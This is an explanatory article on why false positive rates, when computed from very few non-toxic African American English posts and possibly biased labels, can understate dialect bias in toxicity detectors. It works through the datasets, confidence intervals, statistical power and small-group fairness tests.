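# Why false positive rates alone can understate dialect bias in toxic-language detectors

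## Toxicity detectors, dialect and the false positive rate

Toxic-language detectors are programs that mark online posts as toxic so that a platform can remove, hide or review them. A detector has a dialect bias if it flags harmless posts more often in one dialect than in another. The usual check compares the detector's false positive rate in each dialect, which is the share of non-toxic posts it flags. The check needs enough non-toxic posts in both dialects. The Twitter datasets used in most of this research contain very few such posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English common among African Americans but not limited to them, because annotators marked most of the AAE posts toxic.

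### What a detector does

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses "toxic" as an umbrella term for hate speech, abuse, cyberbullying, sexism and obscenity. It describes building a detector in steps. Someone first collects posts, often by searching for keywords, because harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets and a random sample would be almost entirely harmless. Annotators then label each post under written guidelines. Software converts the text into numbers, and a model learns the relation between those numbers and the labels. The finished detector gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and its operator picks the threshold above which a post is flagged. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more toxic ones, so an error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

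When a detector flags a harmless post, fewer people may read it, or nobody may. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, calls this over-moderation. It limits people's chances to express themselves and take part in public debate, and it does more damage when the errors repeatedly affect the same social group, whose members may then take part less.

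Researchers have documented such errors for speakers of African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary. Speakers can leave out a form of "to be" ("She at the library studying") or use a double negative ("I ain't bothering nobody"), as *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) illustrates. Some AAE constructions also contain words that outsiders take for swearing. "His ass" can simply mean "him", a usage that *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) calls the "ass camouflage construction". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested "I saw his ass yesterday" on Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and it received a toxicity score of 95%. The Standard American English (SAE) version, "I saw him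 yesterday", scored no more than 7%.

Toxicity detectors can also misjudge dialect that contains no swear words. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes a feed reader whose rudeness filter, built on Perspective, marked an encouraging post as "very rude". The post included the words "You betta do it sis" and contained no expletive. Resende et al. (2024) found that Detoxify, an open-source detector, scored "Cant fuhgit you" 0.76 and "I can't forget you" 0.03. Perspective scored them 0.24 and 0.04. Although Perspective's score for the African American English version was six times as high, it would have flagged neither version at a threshold of 0.5, while Detoxify would have flagged the African American English one.

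Perspective will soon be gone. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* ends the service on December 31, 2026, with no help for users who need to move elsewhere. The alternatives that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, discuss include Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models that sort text according to a written policy. Anyone who switches has to check the new filter for dialect bias from scratch, and there is reason to: in tests by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, three guard models from 2025 flagged between 26% and 61% of harmless English posts that merely resemble hate speech. (Those tests give no separate figure for AAE, and all three researchers run or advise a company that develops systems for detecting online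 harm.)

### Assigning posts to a dialect

To compare dialects, a researcher must know which dialect each post is written in. Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, and Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, knew of no dataset that annotators had labelled for both toxicity and African American English (AAE). Most studies therefore use a dialect estimator, a model that gives the probability that a text is in a given dialect. The standard one comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*.

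Blodgett and her co-authors built it from census data and 59.2 million geotagged tweets from 2013. They looked up the census block group each tweet came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents there. They then averaged those shares over each user's tweets, giving each of 2.8 million users a profile of four numbers. They regarded this profile as a rough proxy for the user's likely demographics and neighbourhood.

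The model then connects these profiles to words through four "topics", one per population group. Each topic gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and each word in a tweet comes from one of the four. The mix of topics in a tweet follows a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over proportions) with parameter απ, where π is the author's census profile and α controls how closely the mix follows that profile. The researchers set α to 10. Each tweet has its own mix, so the same person can write AAE in one message and SAE in the next. A fitting procedure repeatedly reassigns words to topics until the assignments settle. The probability that a tweet is in AAE is then roughly the share of its words that the model assigns to the African American topic.

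The result agrees well with what linguists already knew. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "dey" or "iont" (for "I don't"), 30 were more typical of the African American topic than of the rest. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping bruh", was about twelve times as frequent in tweets by authors the model aligned with that topic as in tweets by white-aligned authors.

Researchers use different rules to turn a dialect probability into a label. Blodgett and colleagues collected their AAE corpus from authors with a probability of 80% or more, and Xia and colleagues applied the same cut-off to single tweets. Halevy and colleagues lowered it to 60% because they would otherwise have had too few AAE tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) in some experiments assigned each tweet its most probable dialect. A looser rule includes more posts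 but also more mistakes. Among 17 errors that Halevy and colleagues examined by hand, three were toxic tweets that were not in AAE and that the 80% cut-off would have excluded. Very short posts are hard to classify at any cut-off. In Ghimire's sample, a tweet consisting only of "Smh" (shaking my head) has a 90% probability of being AAE.

Researchers use dialect as a stand-in for race because Twitter accounts seldom state their owner's race. The substitution is loose because many African Americans do not write AAE, or do so only in some settings, and some people who write it are not African American. In a corpus of tweets by users who self-reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the estimator's AAE probability and being African American. A gap between dialects is therefore direct evidence of how a detector handles a way of writing, but weaker evidence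 of how it handles Black authors.

### Four cells and four rates

Suppose annotators have labelled 100 posts in one dialect, and a detector has then processed the same posts. Each post falls into one of four cells. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Labelled non-toxic | 15 (false positives) | 45 (true negatives) | 60 |
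| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of posts labelled non-toxic that the detector flags: 15/60, or 25%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of posts labelled toxic that the detector does not flag: 4/40, or 10%.
- The base rate is the share of all posts that are toxic, here according to the annotators: 40/100, or 40%. The share that is toxic in fact may be different.
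- The flag rate is the share of all posts that the detector flags, whatever their labels: 51/100, or 51%.

The FPR divides the 15 false positives by the 60 labelled negatives in the second row. It is easily confused with the false positives' share of all posts (15%) or of flagged posts (29%). Some papers, including that of Halevy and colleagues, call all 60 labelled negatives "true negatives", a term that strictly applies only to the 45 that the detector left unflagged. Other papers report an "FPR" for posts that nobody has labelled. Ghimire did this for 20,000 tweets by assuming that every one was harmless, so the reported figure is actually a flag rate.

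The rates are tied together:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR

In the example, the flag rate is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.51. The FPR is weighted by the share of labelled negatives, which is 60% here but very small in the AAE portion of some real datasets.

### Why the false positive rate became the test

A false negative leaves the targets of abuse exposed to it, while a false positive harms a speaker who has done nothing wrong. For example, a detector tested by Xia and colleagues classed as abusive a tweet about being hungry and dirty that ends "need dat shower and dem calories". Dialect bias is mainly a worry about speakers who are wrongly flagged, and the FPR is the chance that an innocent post will be flagged.

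Fairness theory also provides a formal reason to compare false positive rates (FPRs). In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a criterion called equality of opportunity, under which people who merit a good outcome should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. In moderation, the good outcome is that a post stays up, and the people who merit it are those who write non-toxic posts. The chance that their posts stay up is one minus the FPR, so equal opportunity for speakers of two dialects means equal FPRs. Both Sap and colleagues and Xia and colleagues treat a gap in FPRs as a violation of the criterion and a sign of discrimination.

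The FPR also has a practical advantage, because a difference in base rates cannot by itself produce a gap in FPR between dialects. If the detector from the table, with its FPR of 25% and FNR of 10%, is run on a second dialect in which 80% of the sampled posts are toxic, the flag rate rises from 51% to 77% although the error rates stay the same. Someone who compared only flag rates might call that bias, even though the FPRs are equal. The FPR has this advantage only if the labels are correct.

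Even with perfect labels, the FPR can make a bad detector look good, because a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero. Sabadin and colleagues found a case of this when they ran a keyword filter on Hindi posts in Latin script, while the filter's Hindi entries were in Devanagari. It flagged none of the harmless posts and missed all of the implicit hate. The FPR alone would have made Hindi look like the language the filter treated best.

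A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues established the FPR as the measure of dialect bias. It used two datasets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. DWMW17 (Davidson et al., 2017) holds about 25,000 tweets, gathered with search terms from a database of hate speech and labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. FDCL18 (Founta et al., 2018) holds about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset and split its errors on held-out tweets by estimated dialect. For the network trained on DWMW17, the FPR for the "offensive" label was 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on tweets in white-aligned English, the study's name for SAE. For the "abusive" label of FDCL18, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

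The 46.3% is a share of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, not of all AAE tweets. Because the rate is calculated for one label at a time, that group includes tweets labelled hate speech as well as harmless ones. The gap was reversed for the hate speech label, where the DWMW17 network had a lower false positive rate for AAE (0.8%) than for white-aligned English (3.8%). Overall accuracy did not reveal any bias against AAE, since it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%).

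Later researchers tried to reduce the FPR gap. Xia and colleagues trained a detector to ignore signs of AAE and judged its fairness by the FPR. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* also used the FPR to measure fairness. Halevy and colleagues objected that the FPR was too narrow a basis for judging fairness.

They object that the FPR is calculated only from posts annotated as non-toxic, which can be a small share of AAE posts. In DWMW17, annotators had marked 98% of the AAE tweets toxic, against 80% of the SAE tweets; in FDCL18 the shares were 84% and 26%. The FPR for AAE in DWMW17 therefore covers only about 2% of the AAE tweets. With the rest of its behavior unchanged, a detector could flag all of those tweets or none of them, and its overall flag rate on AAE would differ by only two percentage points. It can therefore flag almost all AAE tweets and still have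 a modest FPR. With so few tweets, the measured FPR can also fall well above or below its true value by chance. And if annotators wrongly marked some harmless tweets as toxic, flags on those tweets count as correct predictions instead of false positives.

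## Counting the non-toxic posts and putting an interval on the rate

Before relying on a false positive rate (FPR), an auditor should check how many non-toxic posts it is based on. The test data of Halevy and colleagues contain between 13 and 26 such posts in African American English (AAE), depending on the dataset. The plus-or-minus figures printed beside the rates do not measure the uncertainty that comes from having so few posts.

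The datasets are old, but researchers still use findings from them. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues cited 2019 studies of these tweets as evidence that detectors penalise AAE.

### Where the posts came from

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built the DWMW17 dataset for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They started with Hatebase, a website where internet users list words and phrases they regard as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, found 33,458 users who had written them, and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. Three or more crowdworkers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its label. By this rule, 76% of the tweets were labelled offensive, 5% hate speech and 16.6% neither.

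Every tweet in DWMW17, including the harmless ones, therefore contains a listed term. Some harmless tweets are in the dataset only because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie".

FDCL18 is closer to ordinary Twitter. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public 1% stream between 30 March and 9 April 2017. They removed spam, plain retweets and tweets in other languages. To get enough abuse, they mixed two samples: 87.5% of the final 80,000 tweets are random, and 12.5% are "boosted", meaning that they contain an offensive word and that software rated their sentiment as strongly negative. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet. (Later releases of the dataset are larger.)

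Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* why a keyword search brings in so much AAE. Some Hatebase terms are common in AAE and far more frequent on Twitter than the rest of the list, so tweets containing them make up much of the sample. They measured two such words in the corpus of Blodgett and colleagues. The n-word spelled with a final "a", which many African Americans use in everyday speech, occurred in about 2.25% of tweets by users who mostly write AAE and 0.15% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. For "bitch", the shares were 1.7% and 0.5%. A search for the first word alone would be fifteen times as likely to catch an AAE tweet as one in Standard American English (SAE).

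The effect on the datasets is large. AAE tweets make up about 20% of DWMW17 but only 1.4% of FDCL18. Part of that difference may come from the dialect estimator, which also relies on word frequencies, so a tweet can count as AAE because of the same word that got it into the sample.

The search also determines which AAE tweets enter the dataset. A tweet about dinner plans is excluded unless it contains a listed term. Annotators mark most tweets with such terms as offensive, which leaves few labelled negatives. An FPR from DWMW17 therefore measures how often a detector flags harmless tweets that contain a listed term, and it is probably higher than the rate for everyday conversation.

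The high toxic rate in FDCL18 is harder to explain, because annotators marked 84% of its AAE tweets toxic even though most of the dataset is random. The boosted part may account for some of this. It contains about 10,000 tweets, and only 1,265 in the whole dataset count as AAE, so a modest number of boosted tweets could make up most of the AAE group. Mislabelling is another likely cause.

Halevy and colleagues also pooled these two datasets with two smaller ones and called the result "Toxic". One of the smaller datasets, by Golbeck and others, contains tweets found with ten keywords and phrases and labelled as harassment or not. It has 92 AAE tweets, half of them labelled harassment. They took only the tweets labelled racist or sexist from the other dataset, by Waseem and Hovy, so it added no tweets labelled non-toxic.

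### How many labelled negatives there are

The table shows the composition of the three datasets. A tweet counts as AAE if the dialect estimator gives it at least a 60% probability of being AAE. The test set is the 10% of each dataset not used in training.

| Dataset | AAE tweets | AAE labelled toxic | SAE labelled toxic | AAE tweets in test set | AAE labelled negatives in test set (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
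| DWMW17 | 4,878 | 98% | 80% | 502 | 13 |
| FDCL18 | 1,265 | 84% | 26% | 117 | 17 |
| Pooled "Toxic" | 6,205 | 94% | 36% | about 620 | 26 |

Halevy and colleagues report percentages and rates, so the counts in the last column are inferred. For DWMW17, they label 2.5% of 502 tweets as negatives, which is 12 or 13 tweets. One of their models has an FPR of 0.308 in every training run and another has 0.846. These rates match 4/13 and 11/13, and no count out of 12 gives either one. For FDCL18, 14.5% of 117 is about 17, and the reported rates of 0.235 and 0.294 match 4/17 and 5/17.

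For the pooled set, Halevy and colleagues give a non-toxic share of 5.7%, which would be 35 of about 620 AAE test tweets. But the printed rates fit a count of 26, not 35. For example, 0.385 is 10/26 and 0.615 is 16/26. Since 26 is about 4% of the AAE test tweets, the 5.7% probably describes the whole pooled dataset and not the test set.

A dataset can contain many AAE posts and still have too few non-toxic ones to give a usable FPR. DWMW17 has almost four times as many AAE tweets as FDCL18, but fewer that are labelled non-toxic. Xia and colleagues faced the same shortage a year earlier, with 49 non-toxic AAE posts.

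Testing on only a tenth of the data makes the shortage worse. The full datasets contain about 100 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic in DWMW17, 200 in FDCL18 and 350 in the pooled data. An auditor can test a finished detector on all of these tweets, provided its developers did not train it on them. Someone training a detector can use cross-validation, training it ten times and holding out a different tenth of the data each time, so that every tweet is tested once.

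Even a correct count of non-toxic posts can overstate the sample size, because the same tweet may appear more than once. When Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber removed duplicates from FDCL18, they had to drop some tweets entirely because annotators had given identical copies different labels. Golbeck's dataset shrank from a reported 35,000 tweets to about 20,000 after its authors removed duplicates. If three of 13 tweets labelled non-toxic are copies of one joke, the detector will treat all three alike, so the sample has only 11 distinct tweets.

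### An interval for a rate based on 13 posts

Suppose a detector flags 4 of 13 tweets labelled non-toxic, an FPR of 0.308. An auditor wants to know the rate the detector would have on an unlimited supply of tweets collected and labelled in the same way. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures this true rate in about 95% of samples.

The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. It is unreliable for small counts. The Wilson interval works better and needs only a pocket calculator. For x flagged posts out of n, with z = 1.96, it is:

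(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

With x = 4 and n = 13, the centre is 5.92/16.84 = 0.352 and the margin is 0.225. The interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.58, so the detector might flag anywhere from one in eight harmless AAE tweets to more than half of them.

The same calculation for one model, N-Gram, on all three datasets shows how this affects a comparison. N-Gram is a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. It flagged the same number of tweets in every training run, so its counts are whole numbers.

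| Dataset | AAE negatives flagged (inferred) | AAE FPR | 95% Wilson interval | SAE FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17 | 4 of 13 | 0.308 | 0.13 to 0.58 | 0.206 |
| FDCL18 | 4 of 17 | 0.235 | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.036 |
| Pooled "Toxic" | 10 of 26 | 0.385 | 0.22 to 0.57 | 0.054 |

In DWMW17, the interval for AAE includes the SAE rate, so these tweets don't show whether N-Gram treats the dialects differently. In the other two datasets, the gap is too large to be chance, even with so few tweets, but its size is very uncertain. On FDCL18, the AAE rate could be anywhere from less than three to thirteen times the SAE rate.

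BERT, a neural language model that Halevy and colleagues also tested, is a borderline case. On DWMW17 its average FPR for AAE is also 0.308, but its rate for SAE is only 0.108, just below the lower end of the AAE interval. The SAE rate is based on roughly 400 tweets and has its own interval of about 0.08 to 0.14, which slightly overlaps the AAE interval. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

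If BERT had flagged three of the 13 tweets instead of four, the p-value would have been about 0.17. With five, it would have been about 0.01. A single labelling mistake among the 13 could therefore change whether the result is statistically significant, and a confidence interval does not account for such mistakes.

A measured false positive rate of zero is easy to misread. If a detector flags none of 13 harmless AAE tweets, the Wilson interval for its false positive rate still extends to 0.23. A detector with a true rate of 0.108 in both dialects would flag none of the 13 in about 23% of samples. A detector with a true AAE rate of 0.20, almost twice the SAE rate, would still flag none in about one sample in 18.

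The textbook method fails here because p = 0 makes the standard error zero. The interval then runs from zero to zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

### How many posts a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. *KAISEN*'s formula gives the smallest gap that a comparison can detect with that power; *KAISEN* (2026) is a method for auditing clinical risk models, but the arithmetic is the same for tweets:

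smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p)/n )

Here p is the typical error rate and n is the number of cases in the smaller group, which for an FPR are the posts labelled non-toxic. Telling a rate of 20% from one of 10% (p = 0.15, with a gap of 0.10) requires an n of about 200 in each dialect. The next table keeps p at 0.15 and varies n. The formula is only approximate for the smallest groups.

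| Labelled negatives in each dialect | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 13 | 39 percentage points |
| 17 | 34 percentage points |
| 26 | 28 percentage points |
| 200 | 10 percentage points |
| 800 | 5 percentage points |

SAE posts are plentiful, but a larger SAE sample helps only a little. With 400 SAE negatives, an auditor needs about 150 AAE negatives to tell a 20% false positive rate from a 10% one. With unlimited SAE negatives, the auditor still needs about 125, so an auditor with fewer than that needs more AAE posts.

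A test with low power often misses real gaps. In the DWMW17 comparison, BERT would have to flag at least five of the 13 AAE tweets for the p-value to drop clearly below 0.05. If the true AAE rate were 22%, twice the SAE rate, that would happen in about one sample in eight. Even at 31%, it would happen in fewer than four samples in ten. An auditor who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" would usually clear a detector that wrongly flags AAE two or three times as often as SAE.

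Other fields have the same problem. In *KAISEN*'s benchmark, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and none of its 78 groups is that large. The median group has 308 patients and the smallest has 30. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, audited a model that predicts reoffending among young people in Catalonia. They left out every group with fewer than 100 people in the test set and still found it nearly impossible to say whether the model was fair. They conclude that having enough members of each group in the test data matters at least as much as having enough in the training data.

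### Chance can exaggerate bias as well as hide it

A small denominator can make the measured FPR too low or too high. If the true AAE rate is 30%, a sample of 13 tweets will give a rate of 8% or less about 6% of the time, which would make a biased detector look harmless. It will give a rate of 54% or more equally often, which would make the detector look much worse than it is. An unbiased detector can also look biased. If its true rate is 0.108 in both dialects, about one sample in six will show an AAE rate of 23% or more, over twice the true figure.

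People who publish or act only on significant results will also overestimate the bias. If the true AAE rate is 22% and a result is significant only when at least five of 13 posts are flagged, every significant result will give an estimated rate of 38% or higher.

So random error does not by itself explain why an FPR would understate bias. But having very few non-toxic posts reliably keeps moderate gaps from reaching significance and sometimes produces an uninformative FPR of zero.

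### Why the printed plus-or-minus figures do not help

Halevy and colleagues print a plus-or-minus figure beside every rate, such as 0.308 ± 0.000 for N-Gram's AAE rate on DWMW17. The plus-or-minus figure measures something other than the uncertainty of the rate, so 0.000 does not mean the rate is precise.

Training a model involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed fixes these choices. Halevy and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds, tested all ten versions on the same tweets, and reported the standard deviation of the ten results. N-Gram's standard deviation of 0.000 means that every version flagged four of the 13 tweets. It doesn't measure how much the rate would vary with 13 different tweets. The standard error for 4 of 13 estimates that variation at about 0.13, and more seeds would not reduce it.

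Ten runs on 13 tweets make 130 predictions, but the sample is still 13 tweets. An auditor who treated the predictions as 130 separate posts would get an interval of 0.23 to 0.39, about a third as wide as the correct one.

The spread across seeds is worth reporting alongside an interval for the sampling error, because the choice of training run can decide whether BERT looks biased. BERT's AAE rate on DWMW17 is 0.308 ± 0.115, or an average of four of the 13 tweets, plus or minus one and a half. Some training runs must therefore have flagged fewer than four tweets and others more, and one tweet is enough to move the p-value from 0.05 to 0.17.

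Counting in tweets also helps in judging attempts to reduce bias. Halevy and colleagues designed an ensemble that passes flagged AAE tweets to a second classifier trained on AAE. It has a lower AAE rate than BERT on all three datasets:

| Dataset | BERT, AAE FPR | Ensemble, AAE FPR | Difference in tweets (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17 | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.6 of 13 |
| FDCL18 | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.8 of 17 |
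| Pooled "Toxic" | 0.300 | 0.277 | 0.6 of 26 |

The improvement is less than one tweet in each case. For DWMW17, Halevy and colleagues note that the rates of the ensemble and two other debiased versions of BERT lie within each other's error bounds. For FDCL18 and the pooled set, they count the lower rate among the ensemble's successes, although the evidence is no stronger than for DWMW17. The ensemble may well work, but these rates are not enough to establish that it does.

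Measuring sampling error requires varying the tweets instead of the seed. Petersen and colleagues do this with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set from the existing one at random, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the metric on the new set, repeat both steps 200 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They also recommend reporting a separate interval for each group, not just the difference or ratio between groups, so readers can see which group's result is uncertain.

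But the bootstrap needs a reasonable number of cases. If a detector flagged none of 13 tweets, every resample of them will also contain no flagged tweets, and the interval will again run from zero to zero.

### What a stricter definition of AAE does to the count

In an appendix, Halevy and colleagues repeated their analysis with the stricter 80% cut-off. Hardly any labelled negatives were left.

| Dataset | AAE test tweets at 60% | Labelled negatives at 60% (inferred) | AAE test tweets at 80% | Labelled negatives at 80% (inferred) |
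|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17 | 502 | 13 | 74 | 0 |
| FDCL18 | 117 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Pooled "Toxic" | about 620 | 26 | 70 | 2 |

The appendix reports an AAE false positive rate of 0.000 for every model on DWMW17, but a note above the tables explains that a zero can also stand for a missing value or a division error. N-Gram flagged all 74 AAE tweets, so its FPR would have been 100% if even one of them had been labelled non-toxic. There must therefore have been no tweets labelled non-toxic to divide by, and the zeros don't show that the models avoid flagging harmless AAE tweets.

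FDCL18 has one tweet left that is labelled non-toxic. A variant of BERT has a false positive rate of 0.100 ± 0.316 on it, exactly what it would be if only one of the model's ten training runs flagged that tweet.

The pooled set has false positive rates of 0.000, 0.050, 0.250, 0.500 and 1.000 for different models, and two labelled negatives would produce all of them. Two models flagged both tweets in every run, while the ensemble never flagged either. These results are as far apart as possible, but the Wilson interval for 0 of 2 extends up to 0.66 and the one for 2 of 2 extends down to 0.34, so both are compatible with the same true rate.

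Halevy and colleagues write that the stricter cut-off produced similar patterns. That can be true of measures that count all AAE posts, but not of the FPR, for which the appendix contains almost no data. Anyone who tightens the definition of a dialect should recount the posts labelled non-toxic and report the FPR as "not available" where there are none.

### Fairness tests for small groups

Many fairness audits call a detector unfair if the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as ten percentage points. This rule treats a gap measured on 13 posts the same as one measured on 13,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a significance test that adapts to the size of the group.

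Their procedure first sorts the cases into four cells by group and prediction. If every cell holds at least 30 cases, it uses the textbook interval for the gap. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation, which initially assumes that all combinations of the four shares are equally likely and then updates that assumption with the observed counts. A computer draws many plausible sets of shares, calculates the gap in each, and removes the lowest and highest 2.5% of the gaps. If the remaining range excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

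Ferrara and colleagues developed this test mainly for gaps in overall prediction rates, but it works for any measure based on true and false positives and negatives. To apply it to an FPR, an auditor enters only the posts labelled non-toxic. For BERT on DWMW17, the counts are 4 flagged and 9 unflagged tweets in AAE, and roughly 43 flagged and 353 unflagged in SAE. The interval for the gap runs from just over 1 to about 47 percentage points, so the gap barely counts as a violation, and it would not count if three AAE tweets had been flagged instead of four.

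Switching to a Bayesian interval matters because the usual methods can give intervals that are far too narrow for small groups. In one of their datasets, Ferrara and colleagues found a group of two people for which the textbook and bootstrap methods gave the same interval, about one percentage point wide. The Bayesian interval was 68 points wide, which is far more sensible for two people.

Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage, whatever the result. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone, and its size depends on how common the unfavourable outcome is overall. If 30% of the population receives that outcome, a group of ten needs six cases before the test detects a disadvantage. If 90% receives it, a group needs at least 35 members, all of whom must have received it. An auditor can work out this limit before running the detector and avoid a test that could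 not detect a disadvantage.

A significance test also needs a starting assumption, which decides the outcome when there is little data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two such assumptions. The optimist presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist presumes that it is unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose a platform tolerates an FPR of up to 20%, and a detector flags 4 of 13 harmless AAE tweets, which gives an interval of 13% to 58%. The detector passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's, because the interval includes rates both below and above 20%.

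For a filter that is about to go live, the pessimist's version seems the better choice. Under the optimist's rule, almost any detector passes if the auditor has few posts, whereas under the pessimist's rule, even a good detector passes only if the auditor has enough posts. The paper's formula should not be used for very small counts because it relies on the textbook standard error. With that formula, a detector that flagged 0 of 13 posts would pass at any limit. An exact calculation requires at least 29 non-toxic posts, with none flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

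Himmelreich and colleagues also criticise an older remedy, proposed by Kearns and others, that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. This prevents false alarms caused by noisy results from small groups, but it does so by allowing larger gaps for those groups. AAE tweets make up 1.4% of FDCL18, so even if a detector flagged every harmless AAE tweet and no others, the weighted gap would be at most 1.4 percentage points.

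Other methods borrow information across groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one statistical model to all groups and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's average with a regression prediction, and the result stays close to the group's average when the group is large. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) adds a way to check whether estimates that borrow information are better than those based only on each group's own data.

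These methods suit an audit with many groups, such as a dozen dialects on several platforms. With only AAE and SAE, each dialect's estimate can draw on data from just one other group, and pulling the AAE estimate towards the SAE estimate would shrink the gap the audit is meant to measure.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow in a different way. They rewrite a group's false positive rate as the overall rate multiplied by a ratio:

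group FPR = overall FPR × (group's share of false positives) / (group's share of negatives)

With raw counts, the result is still 4 of 13. The benefit comes from estimating the two shares with statistical models that use everyone's data, including records without any outcome. In simulations, this approach produced estimates for every group at every sample size, while the older method sometimes had too few cases to produce one.

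This method also assumes that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the model knows a patient's other characteristics. Simulations suggest that, in medicine, the estimates are robust to some violation of this assumption. For tweets the assumption is doubtful, because annotators may label the same message differently depending on its dialect.

When none of these methods gives a clear answer, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the group "unresolved" instead of fair. In its simulations, a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120. It advises auditors to report each group's size, the interval and the smallest detectable gap along with the result. They can then collect more data or merge small groups. If they suspect harm but can do neither, they can examine how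 the system reaches its decisions and which features it uses.

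## False positives that biased labels hide

A false positive rate (FPR) based on thousands of posts can still be far too low if the labels are wrong. If annotators label a harmless post in African American English (AAE) as toxic, it is not counted among the negatives, so a detector can wrongly flag it without raising the FPR. Labelling more posts in the same way narrows the confidence interval but does not correct this bias.

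### How a false positive disappears

Take all the posts in one dialect that are in fact harmless. Annotators labelled some of them correctly and marked the rest toxic. Let a be the share they marked toxic, F0 the detector's flag rate on the correctly labelled posts, and F1 its flag rate on the mislabelled ones. Every flag on any of these posts is an error, so the true FPR is the average of the two flag rates, weighted by the number of posts behind each:

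true FPR = (1 − a) × F0 + a × F1

The reported FPR is F0 alone, assuming that no toxic post is labelled non-toxic. The labelled negatives are then exactly the harmless posts that annotators labelled correctly.

Suppose a sample contains 600 harmless AAE posts and annotators mark 540 of them toxic, so a is 0.9. The detector flags 530 of those 540 posts and 15 of the other 60. The reported FPR is 15/60, or 25%. The true FPR is 545/600, or 91%.

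The 530 hidden errors also improve the detector's other scores, because the auditor counts them as toxic posts correctly caught. The ten mislabelled posts that the detector correctly did not flag count as false negatives.

### When the reported rate is a lower bound

The true FPR is a weighted average of F0 and F1, so it is higher than the reported rate only if F1 is higher than F0. If the detector in the example had flagged 54 of the 540 mislabelled posts, its true FPR would be 69/600, or 11.5%, and the reported 25% would be too high.

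A detector trained on labels from the same annotators as the test set learns which words go with a toxic label. If annotators marked most tweets containing "his ass" as toxic, it will flag new tweets with that phrase, including the harmless ones that annotators mislabelled in the test set. The harmless tweets that kept a non-toxic label are mostly those without such words, so the detector is less likely to flag them.

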